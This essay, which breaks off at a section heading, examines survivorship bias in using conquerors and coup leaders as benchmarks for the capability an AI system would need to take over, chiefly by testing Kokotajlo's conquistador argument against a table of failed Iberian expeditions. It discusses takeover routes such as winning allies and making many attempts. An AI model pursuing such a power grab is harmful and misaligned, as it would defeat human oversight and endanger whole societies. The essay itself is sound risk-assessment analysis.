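# Survivorship bias in using successful human actors as benchmarks for AI threats

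## What does a successful human actor show about a threat from AI?

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that passed a selection and then drawing conclusions about all the cases that entered it. In an early example from Cicero, a friend showed Diagoras of Melos paintings dedicated by people who had escaped shipwreck, as evidence that the gods look after us. Diagoras answered that the drowned had left no paintings. The same error can enter estimates of how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. Researchers who ask how capable an AI system would have to be to seize power or cause a catastrophe have no past case of an AI doing so, so they often study people who did a great deal with little, such as conquerors, coup leaders and hackers. Those people are famous because they succeeded. Others tried with similar means and failed, and lists of examples usually leave them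 out.

A benchmark actor is a person or group whose past success is used to judge how much capability an AI system would need for a similar result. Kokotajlo (2020) uses three sixteenth-century Iberian commanders this way in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the 1973 Chilean military coup.

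### The inference and its three conclusions

Most arguments from a benchmark actor have the same skeleton:

1. A person or small group with limited means achieved a very large result.
2. An AI system could match those means, at least relative to its opponents.
3. So an AI system could achieve a similar result.

Step 2 is a claim about AI systems, and only evidence about AI systems can settle it. Survivorship bias causes errors in step 3, because "could" there covers three conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is an existence proof, a case showing that something can happen but not how often. A stronger conclusion is a likelihood claim, that an actor with this much capability will probably succeed. The third is a threshold claim, that success requires this much capability.

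One success is enough to prove that success is possible, provided the historical facts are right. It refutes the view that an actor can win only if it is stronger than all its opponents combined. Kokotajlo's stated conclusion is similarly limited. He argues that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and that a takeover by a small AI is therefore less implausible than some people think.

One actor's success does not establish the likelihood claim. Suppose that 300 people with the same modest means each make an independent attempt at something, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only five people try and each has a 50% chance, the probability is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A historian would almost certainly find a remarkable success to write about in either case, but the next person to try is fifty times as likely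 to succeed in the second. The historian cannot tell the two cases apart from the success alone; she also needs to know how many people tried.

A threshold claim needs still more evidence, because it means that the actor's level of capability is enough to succeed and that a much lower level is not. A single success establishes neither. The actor may have been lucky, with far less capability than people usually need to succeed, or may have had so much that far weaker people would have succeeded too. Only the outcomes of people at other levels of capability can separate these possibilities.

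### What Wald wrote about the missing aircraft

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers show the statistician Abraham Wald where enemy fire hit the bombers that returned. Most of the holes are in the fuselage and few are near the engines, so the officers want to armour the fuselage. Wald tells them to armour the engines, because the planes hit there are the ones that never returned.

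The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, compared this story with the record and found very little evidence for its best parts. The record consists of two short, rather vague passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who worked with Wald in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, and Wald's own technical memoranda, few copies of which circulated until the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) reprinted them in 1980. In a postscript, Casselman softens his verdict because a later note by Wallis supports the core of the story, that the military leaned towards protecting the parts with the most holes and that Wald reasoned that hits on vulnerable parts would be scarce on returning planes. The scene in which Wald corrects the officers still has no source. Casselman slightly overstates his case when he writes that Wald says nothing about what the military should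 do, since the last memorandum remarks in passing that its results can guide the placing of armour.

What the memoranda contain is more useful here than the anecdote. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, starts from two kinds of data: the total number of planes that went into combat, and the numbers that came back with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on be those returning groups as shares of all the planes sent, and let q be the chance that a plane survives any one hit. Wald assumes in the simplest case that q is the same for every hit, and that every lost plane fell to enemy fire. Then

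a₁/q + a₂/q² + … + aₙ/qⁿ = 1 − a₀

The right-hand side is the share of planes that took at least one hit, including those that were lost. Each term on the left uses the planes that returned with a given number of hits to calculate the share that took that many. If a fraction q² of the planes with two hits return, then a₂/q² is the share that took two hits. In Wald's first example, 400 planes go out and 380 return, 320 of them without a hit and 60 with between one and five hits. The equation gives q ≈ 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time.

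The calculation depends on the figure of 400. If an analyst who knew only about the returning planes used 380 instead, the shares would add up to one, and the only positive solution would be q = 1. Survivorship bias would then make hits appear harmless.

Wald then asks which parts of the plane are vulnerable. In an invented example, the engines make up 26.9% of the target area but have only 19.3% of the holes on returning planes, while the fuselage makes up 34.6% of the area and has 38.6% of the holes. From these differences, he calculates that a hit on the engines is fatal 39% of the time and a hit on the fuselage 5% of the time. He adds that damage to returning planes is not enough to produce this result. If every hole is in one area, the enemy may never have hit the other area, or every plane hit there may have gone down. An analyst needs other evidence of where the hits fell, such as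 the spread of the guns or tests with dummy bullets.

A reader of books about conquerors or hackers usually lacks both of Wald's advantages, because nobody counted the attempts or recorded how strong each one was. Suppose a list of successful network intruders includes no one below a certain level of skill. The list would look the same whether nobody less skilled tried or many did and all failed.

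### Attempts, base rates and thresholds

An attempt is an effort toward a stated goal that passed a stated starting point. The attempt pool is the set of all attempts of one kind, successful and failed, from which a benchmark actor is drawn. For human actors, this pool corresponds to Wald's 400 planes. The base rate is the share of attempts in the pool that succeeded.

The base rate of success can depend heavily on the stage at which counting starts. Suppose that of 100 plots against governments, 40 get as far as moving troops and 20 take power. The base rate is 20% counting from the first conspiratorial meeting and 50% counting from the first movement of troops. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who compares an AI system with a coup leader has to compare them at the same stage, so the 50% figure doesn't apply to a system that has only begun to plan.

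The count also misses unrecorded failures, which are failed attempts that left no trace in the sources or dataset used. A plot that its members abandon after two meetings, for instance, may leave no record. If half of the 80 failed plots in the example went unrecorded, the analyst would see 20 successes among 60 attempts and report a base rate of 33%, although the true rate is 20%.

Even a complete base rate combines strong and weak actors, so it doesn't show how the chance of success changes with capability. Assessing a threat from AI requires the success curve, which gives the probability of success as a function of the actor's capability, with circumstances held fixed. The capability threshold is the capability at which this probability reaches a stated level, such as 10% or 50%.

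A capability threshold can be estimated only after someone states the chance of success it refers to. For example, on an invented capability scale from 0 to 100, the chance of success might follow a smooth, S-shaped curve, with a 1% chance at 24, 10% at 48, 50% at 70 and 90% at 92. Two analysts who agree on this curve could still give 24 and 92 as the capability the task needs, because they have different chances of success in mind. A person who succeeded with a capability of 40 had roughly a 5% chance. Anyone who calls 40 "the threshold" because that person succeeded has unknowingly chosen a 5% threshold, and readers may well assume that success is likely at that level. The choice would matter less if the curve were so steep that the chance of success rose from almost zero to near certainty within a few points, but only data from the attempt pool can show whether it is that steep.

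### Capability and circumstances

"Capability" in these definitions covers more than intelligence. It includes skills, such as planning, persuading or writing code; resources, such as money, soldiers or computing power; and position, which is the access or authority an actor already has. A general commands troops, for example, and a system administrator has passwords. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the AI systems that companies use internally, illustrates the importance of position with a hypothetical company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system. Traditional coups need many conspirators, but this executive needs hardly anyone else. The AI system supplies the skill in that scenario, but the danger also depends on who has access to it.

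This makes step 2 of the inference harder to satisfy than it looks. A system that reasons as well as a colonel but commands no regiment has not matched the colonel, so tests of skill alone cannot show that a system matches a successful human actor. A skilled system might acquire resources and position during the attempt, as some human actors did. An analyst who relies on that possibility should treat the attempt as starting before the actor acquired them, and also count the people who tried to acquire them and failed.

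The outcome also depends on circumstances outside the actor, such as how strong the opponent is, whether it is divided, and whether it expects an attack. According to Kokotajlo, Pizarro reached the Inca empire during a civil war and a plague. Such a case shows that an actor with that capability can succeed in those circumstances, but the result may not hold if either changes. Selection also favors helpful circumstances, because actors who faced weak or distracted opponents won more often and so were more likely to become famous. An analyst who credits the whole result to the winner's talent will therefore overestimate what that talent can achieve.

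Kokotajlo's version of step 2 requires only that an AI be about as cunning relative to its enemies as the conquistadors were relative to theirs. This is sensible, since success depends on the opponent. But it means that the same system can meet the threshold against one opponent and not another, and that the threshold rises when the defenders improve.

Uplift is the increase in a human actor's chance of success, number of attempts or damage that comes from using AI. The term does not cover AI systems that act on their own. An AI tool that makes a mediocre hacker more skilled moves him along the success curve. A tool that lets him attack a thousand targets instead of ten makes him more dangerous without changing his chance of success against each one.

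### The cost of a misplaced threshold

Developers and governments can tie precautions to a capability threshold, for example by tightening security or holding back a release once a system reaches it. If they set the threshold too low, burdensome precautions begin while systems still have little chance of doing the harm, and if they set it too high, the precautions arrive after systems have already become dangerous. Bomber designers had a similar problem because, as Casselman notes, armour is heavy and too much of it spoils a plane's performance.

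The two costs also help decide which probability the threshold should refer to. Suppose a precaution costs C and reliably prevents a harm of size H that would otherwise occur with probability p. On a plain comparison of expected costs, the precaution is worth taking when p × H exceeds C, or when p exceeds C/H. For a harm a thousand times as large as the cost of preventing it, the relevant threshold is the capability at which the chance of success reaches 0.1%. An actor with a 5% chance is well past that threshold, so learning that nineteen out of twenty such people fail would be a poor reason to wait. For a harm only twice as large as the cost, the threshold is a 50% chance, and the same finding would count heavily against acting.

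## How does leaving out failures make modest capability look sufficient?

In an invented example, 400 groups have tried to seize a government, and a historian has a record of them all. Three hundred were weak, and each had a 1% chance of success. Eighty were middling, with a 10% chance, and twenty were strong, with a 50% chance. These chances match points on the S-shaped success curve described earlier, at capabilities of 24, 48 and 70 out of 100.

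| Groups | Capability | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected winners | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 24 | 300 | 1% | 3 | 297 |
| Middling | 48 | 80 | 10% | 8 | 72 |
| Strong | 70 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| All | – | 400 | 5.25% | 21 | 379 |

Suppose the historian writes a book about the 21 groups that seized power and leaves out the 379 that failed. A weak group in the full pool has a 1% chance of winning, but three of the 21 winners, or 14%, were weak. Readers who see only the winners could easily conclude that a clever group can often overcome weakness.

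The impression gets stronger if an author is looking for people who did much with little. The newsletter post *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning*, from One Useful Thing, describes research by George Lifchits and colleagues on press stories about company founders. Journalists select twice, first by writing mostly about founders who succeeded and then by looking for one or two traits that link them. An author who wants to show how little a takeover requires also selects twice. She starts with 21 winners, sets aside the 18 with middling or ample means, and describes the three that were weak. Her readers see neither the 297 weak groups that failed nor the strong groups, which won half the time.

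### From the share of winners to the chance of winning

Bayes' rule, the formula that turns a conditional probability into its reverse, connects the 14% with the 1%:

P(win | weak) = P(weak | win) × P(win) ÷ P(weak)

Here P(win | weak) is the chance that a weak group wins, and P(weak | win) is the share of winners that were weak. With the numbers from the pool, the rule gives

P(win | weak) = 0.143 × 0.0525 ÷ 0.75 = 0.01

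A reader of the book can work out only the 0.143. Calculating the base rate, P(win), or the share of all attempts that weak groups made, P(weak), requires counting the failures.

Very different pools could therefore produce the same book. Suppose that only 42 groups tried, six weak, 16 middling and 20 strong, and that each had a 50% chance of success. The expected numbers of winners are again 3, 8 and 10, but in this pool a weak group really is as likely to succeed as a strong one.

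Knowing one of the missing quantities is still useful. If the historian divides Bayes' rule for weak groups by the same rule for strong groups, the base rate cancels out:

P(win | weak) ÷ P(win | strong) = (3 ÷ 10) ÷ (300 ÷ 20) = 0.02

So if she knew only that weak groups outnumbered strong ones by fifteen to one, she could work out that a strong group was fifty times as likely to win as a weak one. She couldn't tell whether their chances were 50% and 1% or 5% and 0.1%, because that depends on the base rate.

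There is some evidence that readers allow for too few of the failures they don't see. *The Failure Gap* (2026) examined 2.4 million news articles, along with social media and online reviews, and found that people under-report failure in every domain studied. In one case, glowing Amazon reviews of the painkiller Advil lowered estimates of how often it doesn't work from 30% to 7%, while the actual figure was 52%. The estimates were therefore too low even before the reviews lowered them. Coups are very different from painkillers, so the size of the gap may not carry over.

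### Why the least capable winner gets weaker as more people try

The capability of the weakest actor on a list of successes depends heavily on how many people tried. Some readers will look for that actor and conclude that this much capability is enough, since someone did succeed with it.

If ten people each have a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 10%. With a hundred people, it is about 63%. It is also about 63% for a thousand people with a 0.1% chance each, which corresponds to a capability of about 1 out of 100 on the success curve used here. If a thousand such near-novices join the pool of 400, the capability of the least capable winner will probably drop from about 24 to about 1, even though nobody's chance of success has changed.

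An analyst who ignores the number of attempts can misread comparisons between fields. Suppose that two goals are equally hard, but ten thousand people have attempted the first and fifty have attempted the second. The weakest person to achieve the first goal will almost certainly be less capable than the weakest to achieve the second, so the first goal will look easier. Comparisons over time have the same problem. As attempts accumulate, the capability of the weakest winner on record can only stay the same or fall, and an analyst may mistake a fall for evidence that success now requires less capability.

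Errors in the record make the problem worse. Suppose chroniclers overlooked a rich patron or a palace informant in two of the eight middling successes. The list would then show five weak winners when there were only three. An analyst looking for the least capable winner would search among those five, where such mistakes are concentrated.

A single AI system that could make a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

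### How luck comes to look like skill

Leaving out failures also leads to mistakes about why successful actors succeeded. Jerker Denrell, who studies organizations, analyzed this problem in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn from other firms, but the firms they can observe are mostly survivors, and the business press concentrates on the successful ones. Denrell shows that a risky practice can therefore seem to improve performance even if it has no relation to performance among all the firms that tried it.

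Suppose there are 100 bold firms and 100 cautious firms. Half the bold firms gain 30% and half lose 30%, while every cautious firm breaks even, so both kinds average zero. But if a 30% loss puts a firm out of business, a consultant who surveys the 150 survivors will find that bold firms gained 30% on average and cautious firms gained nothing. Denrell argues that, by the same reasoning, firms that concentrate their resources or act on poor information will look better among survivors than firms that diversify or inform themselves well.

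In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that people also need those qualities to fail spectacularly. He told Krakovsky that adding the failures back only partly corrects the bias, because observers tend to call a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't.

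Weak actors have more reason to gamble because a safe plan against a much stronger opponent usually leads to slow defeat. Most of the weak actors who won will therefore have taken enormous risks, but so will most of those who lost. Someone who uses only the winners as benchmarks may conclude that an AI system willing to take such risks could succeed with very little else.

Denrell and Liu (2012) show in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that even the most successful people may not be the most skilled. In their first model, players go through 50 rounds, and the chance of success in each round depends on the player's skill and on past success. Players differ more in how strongly past success helps them than they do in skill. Average skill is highest in the tier just below the players with the very best records.

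A simpler, extreme version of their model shows why. Suppose players compete in 50 rounds. A skilled player has an 80% chance of winning each round, independently of the others. An ordinary player has a 50% chance of winning the first round and then repeats that result in every later round. The ordinary player therefore has a 50% chance of a perfect record, while the skilled player's chance is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. Unless skilled players are vastly more numerous, nearly everyone with 50 wins is ordinary, while anyone with 40 wins must be skilled. *Brilliant*, a column in Time, quotes the pair's conclusion that extreme success and failure are "at best, only weak signals of skill".

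The result depends on early luck compounding much more for some people than for others. This seems plausible for seizures of power, where an early victory can bring money, recruits and allies. It would be much less plausible for a series of unrelated tasks.

One could object that many benchmark actors won more than once, which luck can hardly explain. This is a good objection if the wins were independent. Suppose the 21 winners from the pool of 400 all try again at their original odds. About six win, and five of those six are strong. A second success is therefore good evidence of strength, although most of the 21 fail on their second attempt.

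The answer is much weaker when the first win helps produce the second. Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, describe two evenly matched rivals whose random gains and losses add up over time. Whoever has the higher total at the end of a period wins that period. Over ten periods, the most likely result is that one rival wins every time, and the least likely is that each wins five. The chance of a ten-to-nothing result, calculated from their set-up, is about 35%.

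In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated what happens when luck lasts. They began with 50 firms, each equally likely to have high or low skill. A firm's performance was its skill (1 or 0) plus its luck. In every period, the simulation replaced the worst-performing 10% of firms with new ones. When firms kept their initial luck and it was normally distributed, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising. When they kept luck drawn from a long-tailed distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. When firms drew fresh luck in every period, the share rose under both distributions.

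Suppose half the firms in a new population are highly skilled. If luck is normally distributed, 76% of the firms that score above 1 are highly skilled, as are 94% of those that score above 3. With the long-tailed luck from the simulation, the figures are 67% above 1, 59% above 3 and only 51% above 30. A firm needs so much luck to score above 30 that one extra point of skill hardly affects whether it does. So a commander who won several separate contests, starting afresh each time, is a better guide to what skill can do than one who won a single huge prize.

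### What changes when someone adds the omitted cases

Political scientists use the term "selection on the dependent variable" for choosing cases based on the outcome the researcher wants to explain (the dependent variable). In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested whether well-known arguments built on such cases held up when she included other cases.

Geddes first tested a claim about economic growth. Scholars studying why some developing countries grew so fast usually looked at Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control of labor during their periods of fastest growth, and several scholars concluded that this control had helped. Geddes scored countries on labor control from 1 (free unions and fairly common strikes) to 4 (unions banned or completely controlled by the government, or severe violence against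 workers). She then compared the scores with growth in national income per person from 1960 to 1982.

Among East Asian countries, the repression score accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample of developing countries that included slow-growing ones, it accounted for 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative. Governments in slow-growing countries had repressed labor just as often. The wider sample therefore didn't show the pattern that had suggested the theory, though Geddes notes that comparing two variables can't disprove it, since other factors might hide a real effect.

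She also tested part of Theda Skocpol's explanation of social revolutions, which drew mainly on France, Russia and China. Skocpol argued that military pressure from abroad had contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries with the class and village structures that the theory requires, and found eight wars in which one of them was defeated and was invaded or lost territory. Only one of these defeats, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within twenty years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes admits that defeat is a crude measure of threat, but argues that any measure loose enough to include Mexico and Nicaragua would also add dozens of years in which a country faced a threat and had no revolution.

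Usurpers who failed may have faced divided enemies as often as those who succeeded. If an analyst studies only the successful ones and finds that they all exploited a divided enemy, the analyst can easily conclude that a divided enemy is the key to success, and that a weak AI system that finds one is dangerous.

Selecting on the outcome can also hide a real cause. Geddes points out that a factor that matters across all cases may show no relationship to the outcome among the most successful few. Suppose an analyst ranks famous seizures of power by size and finds that the leaders with more soldiers did no better than the rest. The analyst may wrongly conclude that soldiers hardly matter, because the ranking leaves out the leaders who had few soldiers and failed.

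Random sampling doesn't solve the problem if the failures disappeared before anyone drew the sample. Geddes imagines a sixteenth-century military innovation so important that stronger neighbors conquered and absorbed every state that didn't adopt it. A researcher who sampled eighteenth-century states at random would find the innovation in all of them and so would have no evidence that it mattered.

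The date a story ends can have a similar effect. Geddes's last example is an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, who suggested that Chile's rival groups would eventually learn that inflation gained them nothing. His data ended in 1961, after two years of 5% and 10% inflation, down from 33%. The figures up to 1972 show no sign of such learning. Similarly, an account of a coup that ends on the night of the takeover records a success even if the new government falls a month later.

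Geddes still considers studies of successful cases ideal for working out in detail how something came about and for suggesting possible causes, which researchers must then test on other cases. A detailed history of a benchmark actor can likewise reveal a route to power that nobody had thought to guard.

### When the bias makes the task look too hard

Leaving out failures can also lead an analyst to overestimate the capability needed. In the pool of 400, the average attempt came from a group with a capability of 31, but the average winner had a capability of 55. The gap follows from a general formula. If c is capability and p(c) is the chance of success at that capability, then

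average c of winners − average c of all attempts = Cov(c, p(c)) ÷ base rate

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. As long as more capable actors tend to have better chances, winners will on average be more capable than the people who tried.

Suppose an analyst studies the winners and concludes that an AI system becomes dangerous when it can match the typical winner, which sets the threshold at 55. But eleven of the 21 successes came from the weak and middling groups, all of them below that level. If a developer introduced precautions only at 55, they would come too late for more than half of the successes.

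Suppose that what he wanted was the capability at which an actor has a 10% chance, which is 48 on this curve.

| Capability that the analyst takes from the list of winners | Value | True chance of success there | Error against the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| That of the least capable winner | 24 | 1% | 24 points too low |
| That of the average winner | 55 | 18% | 7 points too high |
| That of the largest group of winners | 70 | 50% | 22 points too high |

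If a harm would be a hundred times as great as the burden of preventing it, the relevant threshold is a 1% chance of success. The least capable winner happens to be at the right capability level for that threshold, while the average winner is 31 points too high. For someone who wants to know when success becomes more likely than not, even the average winner is too weak a benchmark.

The average capability of winners also depends on who tried. If 3,000 weak groups had tried, ten times as many as before, about 30 of them would have won, and the average capability of all winners would have dropped from 55 to 38. An analyst who saw only the winners would conclude that seizing a government had become much easier, even though the success curve was the same.

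## How many expeditions like those of Cortés and Pizarro failed?

The Iberian conquests of the early sixteenth century are unusually easy to check for survivorship bias among the cases used as benchmarks for AI, because many of the failed expeditions left written records. Spanish commanders needed licenses, survivors petitioned the crown for rewards, and chroniclers wrote about disasters as well as triumphs.

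Hernán Cortés, the first of Kokotajlo's three commanders, landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and by 1521 had taken Tenochtitlán, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three faced far larger forces and won with the help of local allies.

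In his June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argued against the view that a dangerous AI would start out in a laboratory with little money and few other resources, and could take over only if its intelligence or technology were so god-like that it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. He later nicknamed one version of this view "the China argument": China is vastly more capable than any one person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than the most powerful human.

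Kokotajlo models a military takeover as a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades people to obey him by looking like the claimant everyone else will end up obeying, and by beating his rivals one at a time. Each victory brings him allies for the next fight. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors by the final assault on Tenochtitlán, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army.

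Kokotajlo thinks technology partly explains the conquests but doubts that it was enough. He suspects that 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He credits the difference to the invaders' strategic and diplomatic cunning, which they had gained from earlier conquests.

### The reply to the charge of cherry-picking

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked unusual cases, and he gave three answers. First, he argued that three enormous conquests by people from one small region within a few decades, followed by dozens of lesser ones, can hardly be a coincidence. Second, when he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, he guessed that similar things were happening elsewhere at the time, searched, and found Albuquerque within about twenty minutes. Third, he wrote that the conquistadors did not have many failures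 for each success, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was no second Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed.

The first answer is somewhat persuasive, because if luck alone produced great conquerors, they should be scattered across the world rather than concentrated in Spain and Portugal. But Spain and Portugal also launched far more long-distance expeditions than anyone else in those decades. They may have had more successes because they made more attempts, even if each attempt had poor odds.

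The successful prediction has the same weakness, because it was only that another success existed. If Iberian captains had made 40 further attempts with only a 5% chance each, the probability of at least one more success would have been about 87%. The search would probably have found a case like Albuquerque's whether such ventures usually succeeded or failed. Predicting the share of failures would have been a better test.

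The remaining claim is that few expeditions failed. After the talk, a participant who goes by orthonormal asked whether any had. Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that this had very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too, and that attempts to conquer India had probably failed before one succeeded. In the comments under the transcript, someone recalled reading that India had been conquered 19 times in 21 attempts, "or something like that". That is a success rate of about 90%, which is roughly what one would expect if the list included only the invasions people remember.

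Dominik Lukeš, who writes about metaphor and historical analogy, told Kokotajlo in a separate exchange that it is important to look at where Europeans failed as well as where they succeeded. He argued that the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China, and that in India they took some disputed territory at the edges and became one minor power among many. The Maya, who had no single empire to capture, held out much better than the Aztecs. Lukeš also objected to the word "conquest", since most people in Mexico and Peru did not come under real Spanish control until much later.

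Kokotajlo replied that by this standard Alexander never conquered Persia. For his purpose, an invasion succeeds when the invaded people lose any realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. This definition is reasonable for someone worried about AI, but it doesn't address Lukeš's point about failures. Another critic said that answering that point would take a careful catalog of every armed expedition to the New World.

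### A list with the failures left in

Sir Walter Ralegh, who failed to find El Dorado, admired the Spaniards for persisting through shipwreck, famine and mutiny until they had enough provinces to "bury the remembrance of all dangers past". The table below lists 23 armed Iberian expeditions that set out between 1507 and 1540. An attempt begins when the expedition departs and succeeds if it leaves Spain or Portugal in control of most of the target for at least a decade. Force sizes are approximate because chroniclers disagree, and they exclude most native allies.

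| Date | Leader | Force | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1507–08 | Albuquerque | 500 | Hormuz | Failed: won tribute, then several captains deserted and he withdrew |
| 1510 | Coutinho and Albuquerque | Up to 2,000 | Calicut | Failed: defenders killed Coutinho and drove off the attackers |
| 1510 | Albuquerque | 1,500 | Goa | Succeeded: took it, lost it and retook it within the year |
| 1511 | Albuquerque | 1,100 | Malacca | Succeeded |
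| 1513 | Albuquerque | Over 1,000 | Aden | Failed: scaling ladders broke and the assault collapsed |
| 1515 | Albuquerque | 1,500 | Hormuz | Succeeded |
| 1517 | Hernández de Córdoba | 110 | Yucatán coast | Failed: Maya forces drove him off and he died of his wounds |
| 1518 | Grijalva | 200 | Yucatán and Gulf coast | No conquest: explored, traded and went home |
| 1519–21 | Cortés | 500 | Aztec empire | Succeeded |
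| 1521 | Ponce de León | 200 | Florida | Failed: local warriors drove off the colonists and he died of a wound |
| 1524 | Alvarado | 400 | K'iche' kingdom, Guatemala | Succeeded |
| 1524–25 | Pizarro, first voyage | 80 | Coast south of Panama | Failed: turned back after hunger and skirmishes |
| 1526 | Ayllón | 600, including settlers | Coast of present-day Georgia or South Carolina | Failed: he died and about 150 survivors left |
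| 1526–28 | Pizarro, second voyage | 160 | Coast towards Peru | Failed: most men went home; he reached an Inca town and returned to Panama |
| 1527–28 | Montejo | 250–400 | Yucatán | Failed: withdrew |
| 1528 | Narváez | 400 | Florida | Failed: four of the 300 who marched inland reached Mexico |
| 1531–33 | Pizarro, third voyage | 168 | Inca empire | Succeeded |
| 1531–35 | Montejo | A few hundred | Yucatán | Failed: withdrew |
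| 1535–37 | Almagro | 500 | Chile | Failed: found little gold and withdrew |
| 1536–38 | Jiménez de Quesada | Over 500, of whom fewer than 200 arrived | Muisca chiefdoms, Colombia | Succeeded |
| 1539–43 | Soto | 600 | Southeast of North America | Failed: he died and about half his men reached Mexico |
| 1540–42 | Coronado | 350 | Southwest of North America | Failed: found no rich cities and returned |
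| 1540–46 | Montejo the Younger | 300–400 | Yucatán | Succeeded in the north; the last Maya kingdom fell in 1697 |

The list is incomplete. It leaves out successes, such as the conquests of Cuba and Puerto Rico. It also leaves out the colonies that Ojeda and Nicuesa attempted on the Caribbean mainland from 1509, where most of the settlers died, as well as Ordaz's expedition on the Orinoco, Mendoza's at Buenos Aires and Gonzalo Pizarro's march towards the Amazon. Atlantic World's *100 Years of Failure*, a podcast episode on Spain in North America, adds later ventures, including those of Luna, Castaño de Sosa, and Leyva de Bonilla and Gutiérrez de Humaña. These eight bring the number of American ventures that ended without a conquest to twenty, well above Kokotajlo's guess of a dozen at most. Small parties that vanished without a record would raise the number further.

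Most short accounts of Pizarro begin in 1532 and so leave out his earlier failures. Ellis, in *Pizarro’s ‘Line in the Sand,’ and our own lines to cross*, describes the low point of the second voyage, in 1527, when Pizarro had retreated to an island off the coast and most of his exhausted men had gone back to Panama. When a rescue party arrived for the rest, he made a speech urging them to stay. It persuaded few of them, and by the usual count only thirteen stayed.

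### The success rate depends on the pool

Depending on which attempts count, the same table gives success rates anywhere from 29% to 100%.

| Attempt pool | Attempts | Successes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 expeditions | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| American expeditions only | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Attacks on Indian Ocean ports | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| All, counting repeated tries at one target by the same leader or family once | 18 | 8 | 44% |
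| Expeditions that met the Aztec or Inca empire | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Expeditions that attacked the Aztec or Inca empire | 2 | 2 | 100% |

One participant in the online debate guessed that there were one or two failures of similar size for every success, which implies a base rate of success between 33% and 50%. Most of the rows fall in or near that range. But only two of the 17 American expeditions (12%) took an empire, so an analyst who cares only about the largest conquests should use a lower figure.

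The last row is the most favorable to Kokotajlo's argument, but it includes only two cases. If each attack had only a 30% chance of success, both would succeed 9% of the time. The attacks also weren't independent, since Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out and copied his strategy of seizing the ruler.

Commanders also chose when to attack. Grijalva met subjects of the Aztec ruler on the Gulf coast in 1518, traded with them and sailed away. Pizarro reached the Inca town of Tumbes in 1528 with a few men, went home for a royal license and more soldiers, and returned to find the empire in a civil war. An expedition that turned back because its odds looked bad isn't counted as an attack, so the success rate among attacks is higher than it would be if commanders had attacked at random times.

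The 100% success rate also falls if we search more widely for similar expeditions. In 1596 just over a hundred Spaniards from Manila landed in Cambodia, killed the reigning king in a night attack and soon afterwards helped put a rival on the throne. By 1599 local opponents had killed nearly all the Spaniards there. The plan was close to Pizarro's, and adding this one case lowers the rate from two out of two to two out of three.

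### Is an expedition that found no empire a failed conquest?

Kokotajlo's best defense is that many of these expeditions never had a chance to conquer anything. Coronado was looking for rich cities that did not exist, so his return doesn't show that 350 soldiers could not have taken one.

The point is a good one for judging how a small force fares against a large state. It matters even more when the attacker is an AI system, which could easily find the governments and companies it would face, without the risk of starvation that explorers faced. A generous version of the correction drops seven of the 23 expeditions: Grijalva, Pizarro's first voyage, Ayllón, Narváez, Almagro, Soto and Coronado. That leaves eight successes and eight failures, a 50% base rate of success.

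That still leaves many failures. Hernández de Córdoba and Ponce de León lost battles to the people they met. The Montejos knew what was in Yucatán, but they needed three campaigns and nearly twenty years to get control of the north. Albuquerque knew exactly where Aden was, but he failed to take it in 1513 and never did. Aden guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and Muslim merchants kept using the route that the Portuguese plan was meant to close, although Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513.

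Dropping those seven is also too generous in a few cases. Narváez's men starved partly because Apalachee warriors harassed them whenever they looked for food. Soto lost men and horses fighting large, well-organized chiefdoms.

### The same commanders in other places

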